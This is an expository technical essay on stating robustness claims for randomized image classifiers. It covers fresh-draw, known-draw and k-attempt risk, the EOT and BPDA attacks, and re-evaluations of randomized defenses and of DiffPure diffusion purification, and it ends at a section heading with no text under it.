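# Stating Robustness Claims for Randomized Classifiers

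## Robustness claims and the ways randomness can enter them

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often get a wrong label by changing the input too slightly for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack because the attacker changes the input but not the trained model. The modified input is called an adversarial example. An attacker might use one to get a spam email into an inbox or a malicious program past a scanner.

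Many proposed defenses use randomness. A randomized classifier draws new random numbers every time it runs, so it may give the same photograph different labels on different runs. This is appealing as a defense because an attacker cannot prepare for numbers that have not been drawn yet. However, it also means that the classifier's robustness cannot be stated in the usual way. An ordinary robustness claim concerns the worst input an attacker could submit, whereas a random label has only a probability of being correct. A claim about a randomized classifier has to combine the worst case with this probability, and the resulting number depends on how they are combined.

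### What a claim covers when the classifier is deterministic

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defender to begin with a threat model, an account of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A defender who leaves it out, they argue, has made a claim that either no experiment could refute or a trivial one would. On knowledge, their default is the white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and the workings of the defense. On capability, the usual device is a budget. The attacker may replace an input x by any x' in a perturbation set

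B(x) = { x' : d(x, x') ≤ ε },

where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is the budget. For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 8/255, a typical setting, each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 8. Real attackers observe no such limits, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend the device because it gives a definite set in which to look for failures, and because a classifier that fails inside so small a set will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

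A deterministic classifier f always gives the same input the same label. To claim that it is robust at an input x with true label y is to assert that f(x') = y for every x' in B(x): nothing in the set changes the label. At any one input the claim is true or false, with nothing in between, and a single x' that f mislabels refutes it. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the matching goal for training into one expression, an average over the data of a worst case over the perturbations:

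average over (x, y) of ( max over x' in B(x) of L(x', y) ).

The loss L grows as the network gives the true label less weight. If the largest loss that any attack within the budget can cause is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed, including those nobody has thought of. Earlier defenders had mostly tested against particular known attacks.

Such a claim differs from the result of ordinary testing because it involves a maximum. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random trial in a billion, a million random trials would expose the fault with a probability of just under 0.1%. An attacker, however, searches for a case that fails instead of sampling at random.

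Nobody can try every x' in B(x), since even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to adjust. Evaluators search instead, and their standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in B(x), usually a random one, and repeats the step

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. PGD uses the sign function to keep only this direction, then moves every value by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π moves any value that is now outside B(x) back to its edge. After tens or hundreds of steps, the evaluator checks whether the label has changed, and often starts again from another random point.

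Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. A PGD evaluation therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Each adversarial x' it finds proves that the classifier is not robust at that test input, but a better search might find one where PGD did not.

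### Where the random draw comes from

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, write f(x; r) for the label that a randomized classifier returns for the input x when its random numbers take the value r, called the draw. Once r is fixed, the classifier is deterministic. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) builds its theory on this fact, treating randomized classifiers as probability distributions over deterministic ones. Published defenses differ in what they choose at random.

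Some defenses randomly change the input. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) describes one that resizes each image to a random size or pads it with zeros at random, and proposes another that adds a random amount to every pixel before reducing the number of colours. In these defenses, r is the size, the padding or the noise. Other defenses add noise to the network's weights or to its activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next.

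A randomized ensemble holds several trained networks and picks one at random for each prediction, so r is the index of the chosen network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) contrasts it with the traditional deterministic ensemble, which runs all its networks, adds up their scores for each label, and returns the label with the highest total.

Purification by a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, is the most elaborate of these uses of randomness. In DiffPure, a defense from 2022, the system adds random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many steps, and an unmodified classifier labels the result. It is not obvious which random numbers belong to r. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part. *Memory Efficient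 Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, treats the removal stage of such defenses as a long sequence of random steps, and the purifier in *NADD* (2026) injects extra noise in both stages. Anyone who wants to hold r fixed, or to analyze an attacker who sees it, has to account for all of this randomness.

Randomness unsettles both of the things that made PGD useful. The gradient now depends on r, so that successive steps under different draws may pull in different directions, a difficulty that attackers meet by averaging the gradient over many draws. And one wrong label no longer settles anything. In the experiments of *Keep It Real* (2025), the output of a diffusion purifier varied so much from run to run that the defense could mislabel images it otherwise got right. An x' that fooled the classifier once may just have met an unlucky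 draw. In place of a verdict, each x' has an error probability,

e(x') = Pr_r( f(x'; r) ≠ y ),

where Pr_r means the probability over the draw r, and an evaluator can only estimate it by running the classifier on x' many times.

### One system, several risks

Suppose a system picks one of three classifiers, f1, f2 and f3, with equal probability for each prediction. All three label x correctly. B(x) contains three inputs, a, b and c, that each fool exactly one classifier. No other input in B(x) fools any of them.

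| Input | f1 | f2 | f3 | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | right | right | right | 0 |
| a | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
| b | right | wrong | right | 1/3 |
| c | right | right | wrong | 1/3 |

Suppose first that the attacker must commit to an input before the system draws r. The best available choice is the x' with the highest error probability, and that probability is the **fresh-draw risk**:

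fresh-draw risk at x = max over x' in B(x) of Pr_r( f(x'; r) ≠ y ).

In the example a, b and c serve equally well, and the risk is 1/3.

Theorists took a little while to arrive at this definition. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) noted that no existing definition of robustness fitted a classifier whose output is a probability distribution over labels. Its own definition compares output distributions, so whether a classifier counts as robust depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) instead defines the loss of a randomized classifier as its probability of giving a wrong label, and its adversary looks for the perturbation that maximizes this expected error. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) likewise extends the risk of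 one classifier to a distribution over classifiers, and notes that with no attacker present, the best randomized classifier does no better than the best deterministic one. This literature usually calls the maximum expected error "adversarial risk", a name that doesn't indicate that the definition involves a choice about when the attacker moves.

Now let the attacker see r before choosing x'. The attacker succeeds on every draw for which B(x) contains anything that works, and the probability of such a draw is the **known-draw risk**:

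known-draw risk at x = Pr_r( some x' in B(x) has f(x'; r) ≠ y ).

With the three classifiers, the attacker waits for the pick, then submits a against f1, b against f2 or c against f3. It wins every time, so the known-draw risk is 1. The formulas for fresh-draw and known-draw risk differ only in the order of two steps, choosing x' and drawing the classifier. For fresh-draw risk, the attacker chooses x' first and must use the same x' against every draw, whereas for known-draw risk it sees the draw first and can choose a different x' each time.

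Known-draw risk can never be the smaller of the two. Choose any x' in B(x). Whenever a draw makes the classifier mislabel x', it is also a draw for which some input in B(x) works, namely x' itself. The draws on which x' succeeds are therefore a subset of the draws on which something succeeds, and a subset cannot have the larger probability. Since this is true of every x', it is true of the best one:

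fresh-draw risk ≤ known-draw risk.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the same inequality for averages over the data: the adversarial risk of a randomized classifier is at most the average adversarial risk of the deterministic classifiers it draws from. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin game in which a player always loses if the opponent can predict their choice. At a given x, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that some input fools, minus the highest probability with which any single input fools the drawn classifier. For the three classifiers, the gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

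The gap is zero when one x' fools almost every draw, because both risks are then 1. More generally, it is zero whenever a single x' fools every draw that any allowed input can fool. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a family of two-label classifiers with this property, whose boundaries are nested like contour lines on a map. An attacker who crosses the farthest boundary within reach has also crossed all the nearer ones, so the same input fools every vulnerable classifier.

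The opposite extreme is a random draw from infinitely many linear classifiers. Each one's boundary touches the ball B(x) at exactly one point, and that point is different for each classifier. Every classifier has an input that fools it, so known-draw risk is 1. A point chosen before the draw has probability zero of fooling the drawn classifier, so fresh-draw risk is 0. The example is artificial, and a real defense will lie somewhere between the two families. Finding out where requires measuring both risks.

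Both of these risks allow the attacker a single submission. Many attackers can try again, and the **k-attempt risk** is the probability that at least one of k submissions gets a wrong label. If every submission meets an independent fresh draw, earlier results tell the attacker nothing about the next draw, and the best plan is to keep sending the input with the highest error probability. Then

k-attempt risk at x = 1 − (1 − fresh-draw risk)^k.

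Submitting the input a twice succeeds with probability 5/9, and submitting it ten times succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)^10, or 0.983. Lucas and colleagues reach the same formula from the defender's side. A classifier that is right with probability p on one run is right on all of N runs with probability p^N. For a deterministic classifier, p is either 0 or 1, so p^N equals p and sending the same input again gains the attacker nothing. The same is true of a randomized classifier that reuses one fixed seed.

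Known-draw risk does not limit the probability that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If one x' fools a tenth of the draws and no other input fools any, fresh-draw risk and known-draw risk are both 0.1, yet at least one of ten attempts with fresh draws succeeds with probability 0.651. Against this system, an attacker who can read the random numbers but has one try is much weaker than one who knows nothing about them but has ten. Even at a fresh-draw risk of one in a thousand, at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds with probability 0.63.

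A defender can also take the gamble out of the prediction by running many draws and returning the most frequent label. Over all possible draws this **majority vote** is a deterministic classifier,

v(x) = the label c for which Pr_r( f(x; r) = c ) is largest,

and its risk follows the old all-or-nothing rule:

vote risk at x = 1 if some x' in B(x) has v(x') ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

At least two of the three classifiers are right at every point of B(x), so the vote is right throughout and its risk is 0. Voting can also increase risk. If a fooled both f1 and f2, fresh-draw risk would be 2/3 and vote risk would be 1. A vote can go wrong at x' only if at least half of the draws go wrong there, so vote risk is 0 whenever fresh-draw risk is below one half, and it is never more than twice the fresh-draw risk.

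The vote in the example is exact because the system can run all three classifiers. Random noise has too many possible draws to run them all, so the system has to vote over a sample. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label, used 100 copies in its original form, as Lucas and colleagues report. A sampled vote is still random. If the example system voted over three independent picks, with repeats allowed, it would mislabel input a with probability 7/27, about 0.26, because it may pick the weak classifier at least twice. With 101 picks the probability drops to about 0.0003, but an attacker with a thousand attempts would still have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once.

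An ensemble's prediction also depends on whether its members contribute labels or scores to the vote. Suppose there are two labels, and on some input classifier f1 gives the wrong one a score of 0.95, while f2 and f3 each give the right one 0.6. Counting labels gives the right answer, by two votes to one. Adding scores gives the wrong answer, by 1.75 to 1.25. A vote risk of 0 when counting labels therefore does not establish the risk of a deterministic ensemble that adds scores.

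### Chance in the test set and chance in the draw

All of these are risks at a single input x. Defenders publish robust accuracy, which is averaged over a test set. This single percentage combines the randomness in which inputs are sampled with the randomness in the classifier's behavior on each input, without separating the two.

Two systems with the same average fresh-draw risk can have very different robust accuracy when the attacker gets repeated attempts. For 30% of test inputs, system A has an x' that works on every draw, and for the other 70% no x' ever works. For every test input, system B has an x' that works on 30% of draws. Both have an average fresh-draw risk of 0.3, so a results table would list each at 70% robust accuracy. If the attacker gets ten attempts per input, system A stays at 70%, while system B falls to 0.7^10, below 3%. The k-attempt risk for a test set is the average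 of the k-attempt risks of its inputs, and it cannot be calculated from the average fresh-draw risk alone.

Running the evaluation a second time would not reveal the difference between the systems to someone who looks only at the total. Sharad and colleagues note that the success rate of an attack on a randomized classifier is a random variable. But on 10,000 test inputs, system B's measured robust accuracy would typically change by only about half a percentage point between runs, even though 42% of the individual results would flip. A narrow error bar on the average means only that the evaluator has measured the average precisely. To distinguish the systems, the evaluator has to run each attacked input many times and report how the error probabilities vary across inputs.

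Recent evaluations tend to follow the fresh-draw convention. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on full-resolution web-shop pages. Its attack on a randomized defense averages over two noise draws at every step, and the finished perturbations are then scored on fresh draws. It also takes the worst case over three perturbations for each page. Taking the worst case after scoring can make the result harder to interpret. If each perturbation is scored on its own draw, the attacker gets three attempts and needs only one to succeed, so the result is higher than the fresh-draw risk for a single submission.

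Researchers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about which number a robustness claim should state. The same three classifiers have a risk of 0 when all of them vote and 1/3 when the system picks one at random. With the random pick, the risk rises to 0.983 if the attacker can try ten times and to 1 if the attacker sees the pick beforehand. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use fresh-draw risk because they care about the long-run average error rate. Lucas and colleagues count repeated attempts because their attacker needs to succeed only once.

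## How averaging over the randomness broke randomized defenses

In 2018 a small change to PGD cut the measured accuracy of three prominent randomized defenses to zero. The attackers submitted one input and chose it before the classifier drew its random numbers, which gave the defenses every advantage that the fresh-draw risk allows.

### Why one draw misleads and what averaging does

Raising a pixel value can increase a randomized classifier's loss on some draws and decrease it on others. Suppose it increases the loss on 60% of draws and decreases it by the same amount on the other 40%. An attacker who has to choose the input before the draw should raise the value. But the gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time, and because PGD keeps only the sign, it then moves the value a full step the wrong way. Across a whole image, each step moves many values the wrong way, and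 the next step, under a new draw, undoes part of its progress.

Holding one draw fixed for the whole attack removes the conflict between steps, but PGD then finds an input that fools f(x; r) for that particular r. The system will use a different one.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) changes what the attacker maximizes. Anish Athalye and three co-authors introduced it in 2017, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned it on randomized defenses. Write L(x', y; r) for the loss at x' when the draw is r. The attacker looks for

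max over x' in B(x) of E_r[ L(x', y; r) ],

where E_r is the average over all draws. PGD needs the gradient of that average, and there may be far too many draws to try them all. Fortunately the gradient and the average can change places:

∇ E_r[ L(x', y; r) ] = E_r[ ∇L(x', y; r) ].

An average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, which the attacker can estimate from a sample. (The exchange requires that the probabilities of the draws do not themselves depend on x'. Random resizing and added noise meet this condition.) The attack then runs as follows:

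1. Draw m fresh values r_1, …, r_m from the distribution that the defense uses.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input under each of them.
3. Average the m gradients: g = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(x_now, y; r_j).
4. Take the usual PGD step with the sign of g, and return to step 1.

When the steps run out, the evaluator scores the finished input on draws that played no part in the attack.

A larger m reduces noise but requires more computation. For the pixel value above, an average over 25 draws gives the wrong direction about 15% of the time, and an average over 101 draws about 2% of the time. The noise in g shrinks with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many draws. An attack with k steps and m draws per step computes k × m gradients, and *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses this product to measure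 an attack's strength. A typical modern attack uses 200 steps and 20 draws per step, which is 4,000 gradients for each image. A graphics processor with enough memory can compute the draws within one step in parallel, but it has to take the steps in sequence.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues coined the term **obfuscated gradients** for defenses whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Rounding and similar operations cause shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong. Very deep computations can make a gradient vanish or explode. Defenses that draw random numbers at prediction time produce **stochastic gradients**, which differ from one draw to the next. All of these stop PGD from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist.

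To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and by the team's count the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The attack on the partially broken defense, Defense-GAN, succeeded 45% of the time. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. The other two papers used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, and the attacks could not push robustness below what those papers claimed.

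Three of the seven defenses relied on random draws. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image. Dhillon and colleagues randomly switched off some of the network's activations, tending to keep the large ones. Guo and colleagues tested several transformations of the image. The strongest either dropped random pixels and filled them in again or rebuilt the image from patches of clean photographs.

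| Defense | Data and budget | Accuracy in the defenders' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie | ImageNet, 0.031 per pixel value | 32.8% | 0% |
| Dhillon | CIFAR-10, 0.031 per pixel value | tested with a single gradient step only | 0% |
| Guo | ImageNet, root-mean-square change of 0.05 | above 60% | 0% |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet is much harder, with larger photographs and a thousand classes. The budget of 0.031 is about 8/256. The summary table in *Obfuscated Gradients* lists a budget of 0.005 for Guo's defense, but the text gives 0.05, and Gao and colleagues also give 0.05 when they replicate the attack.

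Xie and colleagues had tried an attack that averages over draws, but only over a small set of fixed patterns. It brought accuracy down only to 32.8%, because the perturbations overfitted to those patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. There are 12,528 patterns, counting 32 possible sizes and every position of the resized image inside the padded frame. EOT doesn't have to go through them all, because it samples new ones at each step. The version that Gao and colleagues reran samples 30 per step for 1,000 steps.

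The single-step test of Dhillon's defense did not average over draws or steps. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix the defense's exploding gradients, which came from dividing by numbers close to zero. Swapping the gradient and the average is not strictly valid for this defense, because the chance that an activation survives depends on its size and therefore on x'. The averaged gradient omits that dependence, but the attack still succeeded.

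Guo's best transformations were random and had no usable derivative, so the attack combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the defense unchanged in the forward direction, then computes the gradient as though the component with no usable derivative were a similar smooth function. For a transformation that returns roughly the image it receives, that function can be the identity. Guo and colleagues had credited the defense's robustness largely to the attacker's lack of access to the randomness. Athalye and colleagues concede in a footnote that the defense may be stronger against someone who does not know exactly how the patching works.

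In all three cases the attacker knew the distribution of r but not the draw, and the defenses still failed. Athalye and colleagues also scored Xie's defense under a stricter rule, which counts an attack on an image as successful only if the classifier is wrong in all ten runs. Accuracy was still 0.0%, and under the same rule accuracy for Dhillon's defense was below 10%.

The stricter rule matters because it shows that a single input fooled almost every draw. Fresh-draw and known-draw risk were therefore nearly equal, and a majority vote would not have helped. In practice, Xie's defense behaved like a deterministic classifier with a noisy gradient.

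### Checks that would have caught the failures

In a checklist published the following year, Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators of randomized defenses average over the randomness, as EOT does, but first remove it. The evaluator fixes one value of r for all predictions and runs the attack. The classifier is now deterministic, so the attack should succeed if the designers are right that randomness protects it. If the attack fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, and the evaluator should find and fix the cause. Only then should the evaluator restore the randomness, gradually, checking that the success rate begins to fall.

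The order is useful because randomness can hide other faults. Noisy gradients and exploding gradients both make a classifier look robust in a results table. Fixing r removes the noise but not the explosion, so this check would have immediately exposed the division by tiny numbers in Dhillon's defense.

Carlini and colleagues also warn that a defense with exponentially many possible draws is not necessarily exponentially harder to attack, because an input that fools a moderate number of draws will often fool the rest. Xie's defense, with 12,528 patterns, is a small example. Under the checklist, the threat model should state what the attacker knows about the randomness, and evaluators should double the number of attack steps to see whether the success rate still rises.

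A standard cross-check is much less useful against randomized defenses. Evaluators who suspect a faulty gradient often try an attack that only queries the classifier and uses no gradients. If it beats the gradient attack, the gradient was at fault. But Carlini and colleagues observe that randomized models are the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail, because the answers to the queries are noisy too. When both kinds of attack fail against a randomized defense, their agreement is weak evidence, since the same noise may have defeated both.

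### Gao and colleagues on stochastic pre-processing

EOT soon became the standard attack on randomized defenses, and its success encouraged the idea that randomness at least forces attackers to use something more elaborate than ordinary PGD. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating published EOT attacks without averaging, using one random draw per step. The attack on Guo's defense succeeded in 99.0% of cases, compared with 100% using 30 draws per step. The attacks on Xie's and Dhillon's defenses both succeeded in 100% of cases. The first used 200 gradients per image instead of the original 30,000, and the second used a tenth of the original number. In most of these reruns, they gave PGD more steps, smaller steps or both.

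As explained earlier, the gradient from a single draw is a poor guide, but a sequence of small steps, each under a new draw, averages the gradients along the way. In the example with the 60/40 pixel, a hundred tiny steps produce a net movement of about twenty steps in the right direction. The attacks in the original evaluations failed because they took a single step, used a fixed set of draws, or took too few steps.

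Averaging within each step starts to help when the noise is large. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried to make it output a particular wrong label. Using 1,000 gradients either way, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of 10 draws and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw. They report in their appendix that plain PGD does best with small steps and EOT with larger ones, presumably because an averaged gradient is reliable enough to justify moving further. Comparing the two at a single step size may therefore accidentally favor one of them.

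Most of the older defenses did not have enough randomness to hinder even a simple attack. Defenses with more randomness face a different problem, which Gao and colleagues call a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A classifier is invariant to a defense's randomness if the random draw never changes its label. Strong random transformations ruin an ordinary classifier's accuracy, so defenders retrain it on transformed images until it classifies them accurately. But a classifier that has learned to ignore the transformation gives the same answer with or without it, so the transformation no longer protects it.

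They prove this in a model with one-dimensional inputs. Each input has label −1 or +1 and comes from a bell curve centered on its label with standard deviation 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by up to 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input before classifying it. Retraining moves the decision boundary to offset the noise's mean, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise.

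| Version | Correct without attack | Share of those that stay correct under attack | Correct both with and without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues report the first two columns of percentages. They define robust accuracy as the second, which is a share of only the inputs that the classifier got right to begin with. By this measure, the defense appears to raise robustness from 59.4% to 70.4%. But the last column, the product of the other two, shows that exactly half of all inputs are safe in every version. Robust accuracy rose because the defense made the classifier wrong on more clean inputs, which then dropped out of the denominator. Gao and colleagues also attribute the apparent robustness to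 errors that the defense introduces. When a paper reports robust accuracy for a randomized defense, readers should check whether it is a share of all inputs or only of those the classifier first got right.

Their experiments on real networks showed a similar but less extreme pattern. On CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 and an ordinary network, the attack produced its chosen label only 1.1% of the time, but the network classified just 14.7% of clean images correctly, when guessing gives 10%. After retraining on noisy images, clean accuracy was 77.9% and the attack succeeded 29.5% of the time. At a standard deviation of 0.5, retraining raised clean accuracy from 12.3% to 71.1% and attack success from 0% to 18.1%. Retraining therefore reduced robustness, but this attack still usually failed against the retrained networks. The result was more extreme for BaRT, a defense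 that chains together random image transformations. With up to six of its 25 transformations, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack succeeded almost every time.

### Diffusion purification under secret draws

The diffusion purifier DiffPure appeared in the same year, but attacking it took too much compute for Gao and colleagues. An early trial on eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours. They instead argued from theory that adding noise lowers invariance and removing the noise restores it, so a perfect purifier should leave the classifier about as vulnerable as before. They also thought that DiffPure's own evaluation used too few steps (100) and draws (20 to 30), since simpler defenses had taken more.

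Later evaluations confirm the suspicion about the attack. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value and the random draws kept secret. DiffPure's designers tested it with two classifiers, a smaller and a larger version of the same network design.

| Evaluation | How it computed the gradient | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's own (2022) | adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
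| Lee and Kim | shortened purification | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | full purification | not reported | 45.83% |

Purification runs a large network many times in sequence, and ordinary backpropagation needs too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every run. DiffPure avoids this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

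Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, in which the attacker removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and backpropagates through them directly. The gradient comes from a slightly different purifier, but the finished input goes to the real one. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Only the gradient differed between the two runs, so the adjoint method had overstated DiffPure's accuracy under attack by more than 27 percentage points.

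The choice of attack also mattered. The DiffPure paper used AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks and the standard test for deterministic networks. With the better gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, nearly 17 points above the PGD figure. Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against another purifier, and they recommend PGD with EOT for this family of defenses.

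Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, went back to the full purification. They used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest when needed, but takes more time. Their figure of 45.83% should be compared with Lee and Kim's 51.13% for the larger classifier, an improvement of about five points. The 46.84% figure is for a different network, and comparing against it would make the improvement look like one point.

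They then checked for convergence, as Carlini and colleagues advise. Forty draws per step gave 45.64% and 400 steps gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs, so more draws or steps would not have lowered the number. *MEFA* (2026) continues this work with a framework that computes full gradients in less memory.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) held the number of PGD steps at 20 and changed only the number of draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% with one draw and 55.96% with ten, and three other purifiers lost between 12 and 13 points. The comparison probably overstates the effect of averaging itself, because the ten-draw attack also computed ten times as many gradients. Gao and colleagues would compare it with 200 steps of one draw each. Either way, the one-draw figure was far too high. The attack in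 *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) averages over two draws per step, so that paper's figures may be somewhat inflated too. Rerunning the attack with more draws would settle it.

DiffPure, however, has held up better than the 2018 defenses. After two rounds of stronger attacks, it still classifies almost half of the test images correctly, although the theory of Gao and colleagues suggested that it might keep little or no robustness. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the most damaging direction differs from draw to draw, so even a perfect estimate of the average gradient can point in a direction that is only moderately harmful for any one draw. They plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 images and found it fairly flat along the path that EOT takes but steep along the path of an attacker who knows the draw. DiffPure loses most of its robustness against such an attacker.

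The one-dimensional model could not have predicted this, because its attacker has only two directions to choose from, and for a given label the same one is harmful on every draw. The boundaries are nested, as in the two-label family of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, so the fresh-draw and known-draw risks are equal by construction. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the harmful directions can differ from draw to draw. DiffPure seems to have a substantial gap between the two risks, while Xie's defense had almost none. Researchers dispute, among other things, whether that gap should be called robustness.

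DiffPure also illustrates the weakness of gradient-free checks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three query-based attacks and one that transfers adversarial examples from an undefended network. DiffPure's accuracy under the four averaged 92.2%. Lee and Kim, using PGD with EOT at the same budget on the same data, measured 34.3%. The two teams configured the purifier differently, which could explain some of the 58-point gap but hardly all of it. Li and colleagues interpret such black-box results as a sign that purification is practical against realistic attackers. They may be right about attackers limited to a few thousand queries, but the results don't establish worst-case robustness.

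### Attacks that leave the perturbation set

An attack refutes a claim only if it uses changes that the claim covers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that is claimed to resist changes with a total (Euclidean) size of at most 1.5. Showing that small changes to every pixel value defeat it is useful research, but it does not break the defense, which was never claimed to resist them. Athalye and colleagues kept to the budget that each defender had stated, so their results count as refutations.

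All the figures in the table above use DiffPure's own budget of 8/255, so they bear directly on its claim. Li and colleagues also attacked a faster version of DiffPure, whose accuracy was 60.8% under a Euclidean budget of 1.0 and 44.3% under a budget of 12 on the sum of all changes. These results measure robustness to different attacks, so they do not revise the published 71.29%. The 60.8% figure is also not comparable with DiffPure's published Euclidean results, which used a budget of 0.5.

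The same caution applies to *DiffBreak* (2025) by Kassis and colleagues. They argue, in part, that earlier evaluations computed the gradient through the purifier incorrectly, and tests with corrected gradients at 8/255 are relevant to the original claim. Their strongest attack, however, makes smooth, low-frequency changes across the whole image that can exceed the 8/255 limit. Its success suggests that purifiers may not stop an attacker whose only constraint is that the image must look unaltered. That is arguably the attacker people care about, but a purifier could fail against such an attacker and still meet its published claim.

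### What is left when an attack fails

DiffPure's 71.29% was accurate for one attack, but it overestimated worst-case accuracy in B(x) by at least 25 points. The 45.83% figure also comes from a single attack. The convergence checks show that this attack had converged, but they cannot rule out a different search that does better, just as running more steps with adjoint gradients would not have revealed the fault in the adjoint method.

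EOT can miss the input with the highest error probability because it maximizes the average loss, while the fresh-draw risk depends on how often the label is wrong. Suppose a problem has two labels and two candidate inputs. The first input gives the true label a score of 0.001 on 30% of draws and 0.9 on the rest. The second gives it a score of 0.45 on 60% of draws, just low enough for the wrong label to win, and 0.9 on the rest. With the usual logarithmic loss, the first input has an average loss of 2.15 and the second 0.52, so EOT selects the first, even though its error probability is 0.3 and the second's is 0.6. Averaging the scores instead of the losses would not help, since the true label's average score is 0.63 for both inputs. In practice, following the average gradient works poorly against randomized ensembles, and ARC, an attack designed for them, does better.

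Sampling the test images adds a smaller uncertainty. Li and colleagues, like DiffPure's designers, attacked only 512 images because the attacks take so much compute. At an accuracy near 46%, that sample size gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, which the reported spread between repeated runs on a fixed subset does not include. Differences of a point or two between evaluations of DiffPure therefore mean very little.

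Allowing for that sampling error, an attack that respects the budget and scores its inputs on fresh draws gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, as PGD does for a deterministic classifier. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 against a single submission with a secret draw is at most about 46%, and it could be much lower because nobody has ruled out stronger attacks.

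## The case for randomness as protection

Defenders who keep randomness in the running system argue that several versions of a classifier may each have a weak spot, but in different places. An attacker who must submit an input before the system picks a version can aim at only some of them. On this view, an attack that waits for the draw is an unfair test, because no sensible operator reveals the random numbers in advance. The number to report is therefore a bound on the fresh-draw risk, which is the risk when the system picks a version after the input is submitted.

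Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take this view. They assume that the attacker has full white-box access and unlimited queries, and that the only secret is the randomness behind each prediction, which the attacker can neither see nor influence.

The defenses that EOT broke in 2018 do not refute this argument. They failed because their random versions shared weak spots, so one input fooled nearly all of them. The argument depends on whether anyone can build versions with different weak spots, and whether picking among them at random then achieves something no deterministic classifier can.

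### A game without a stable deterministic answer

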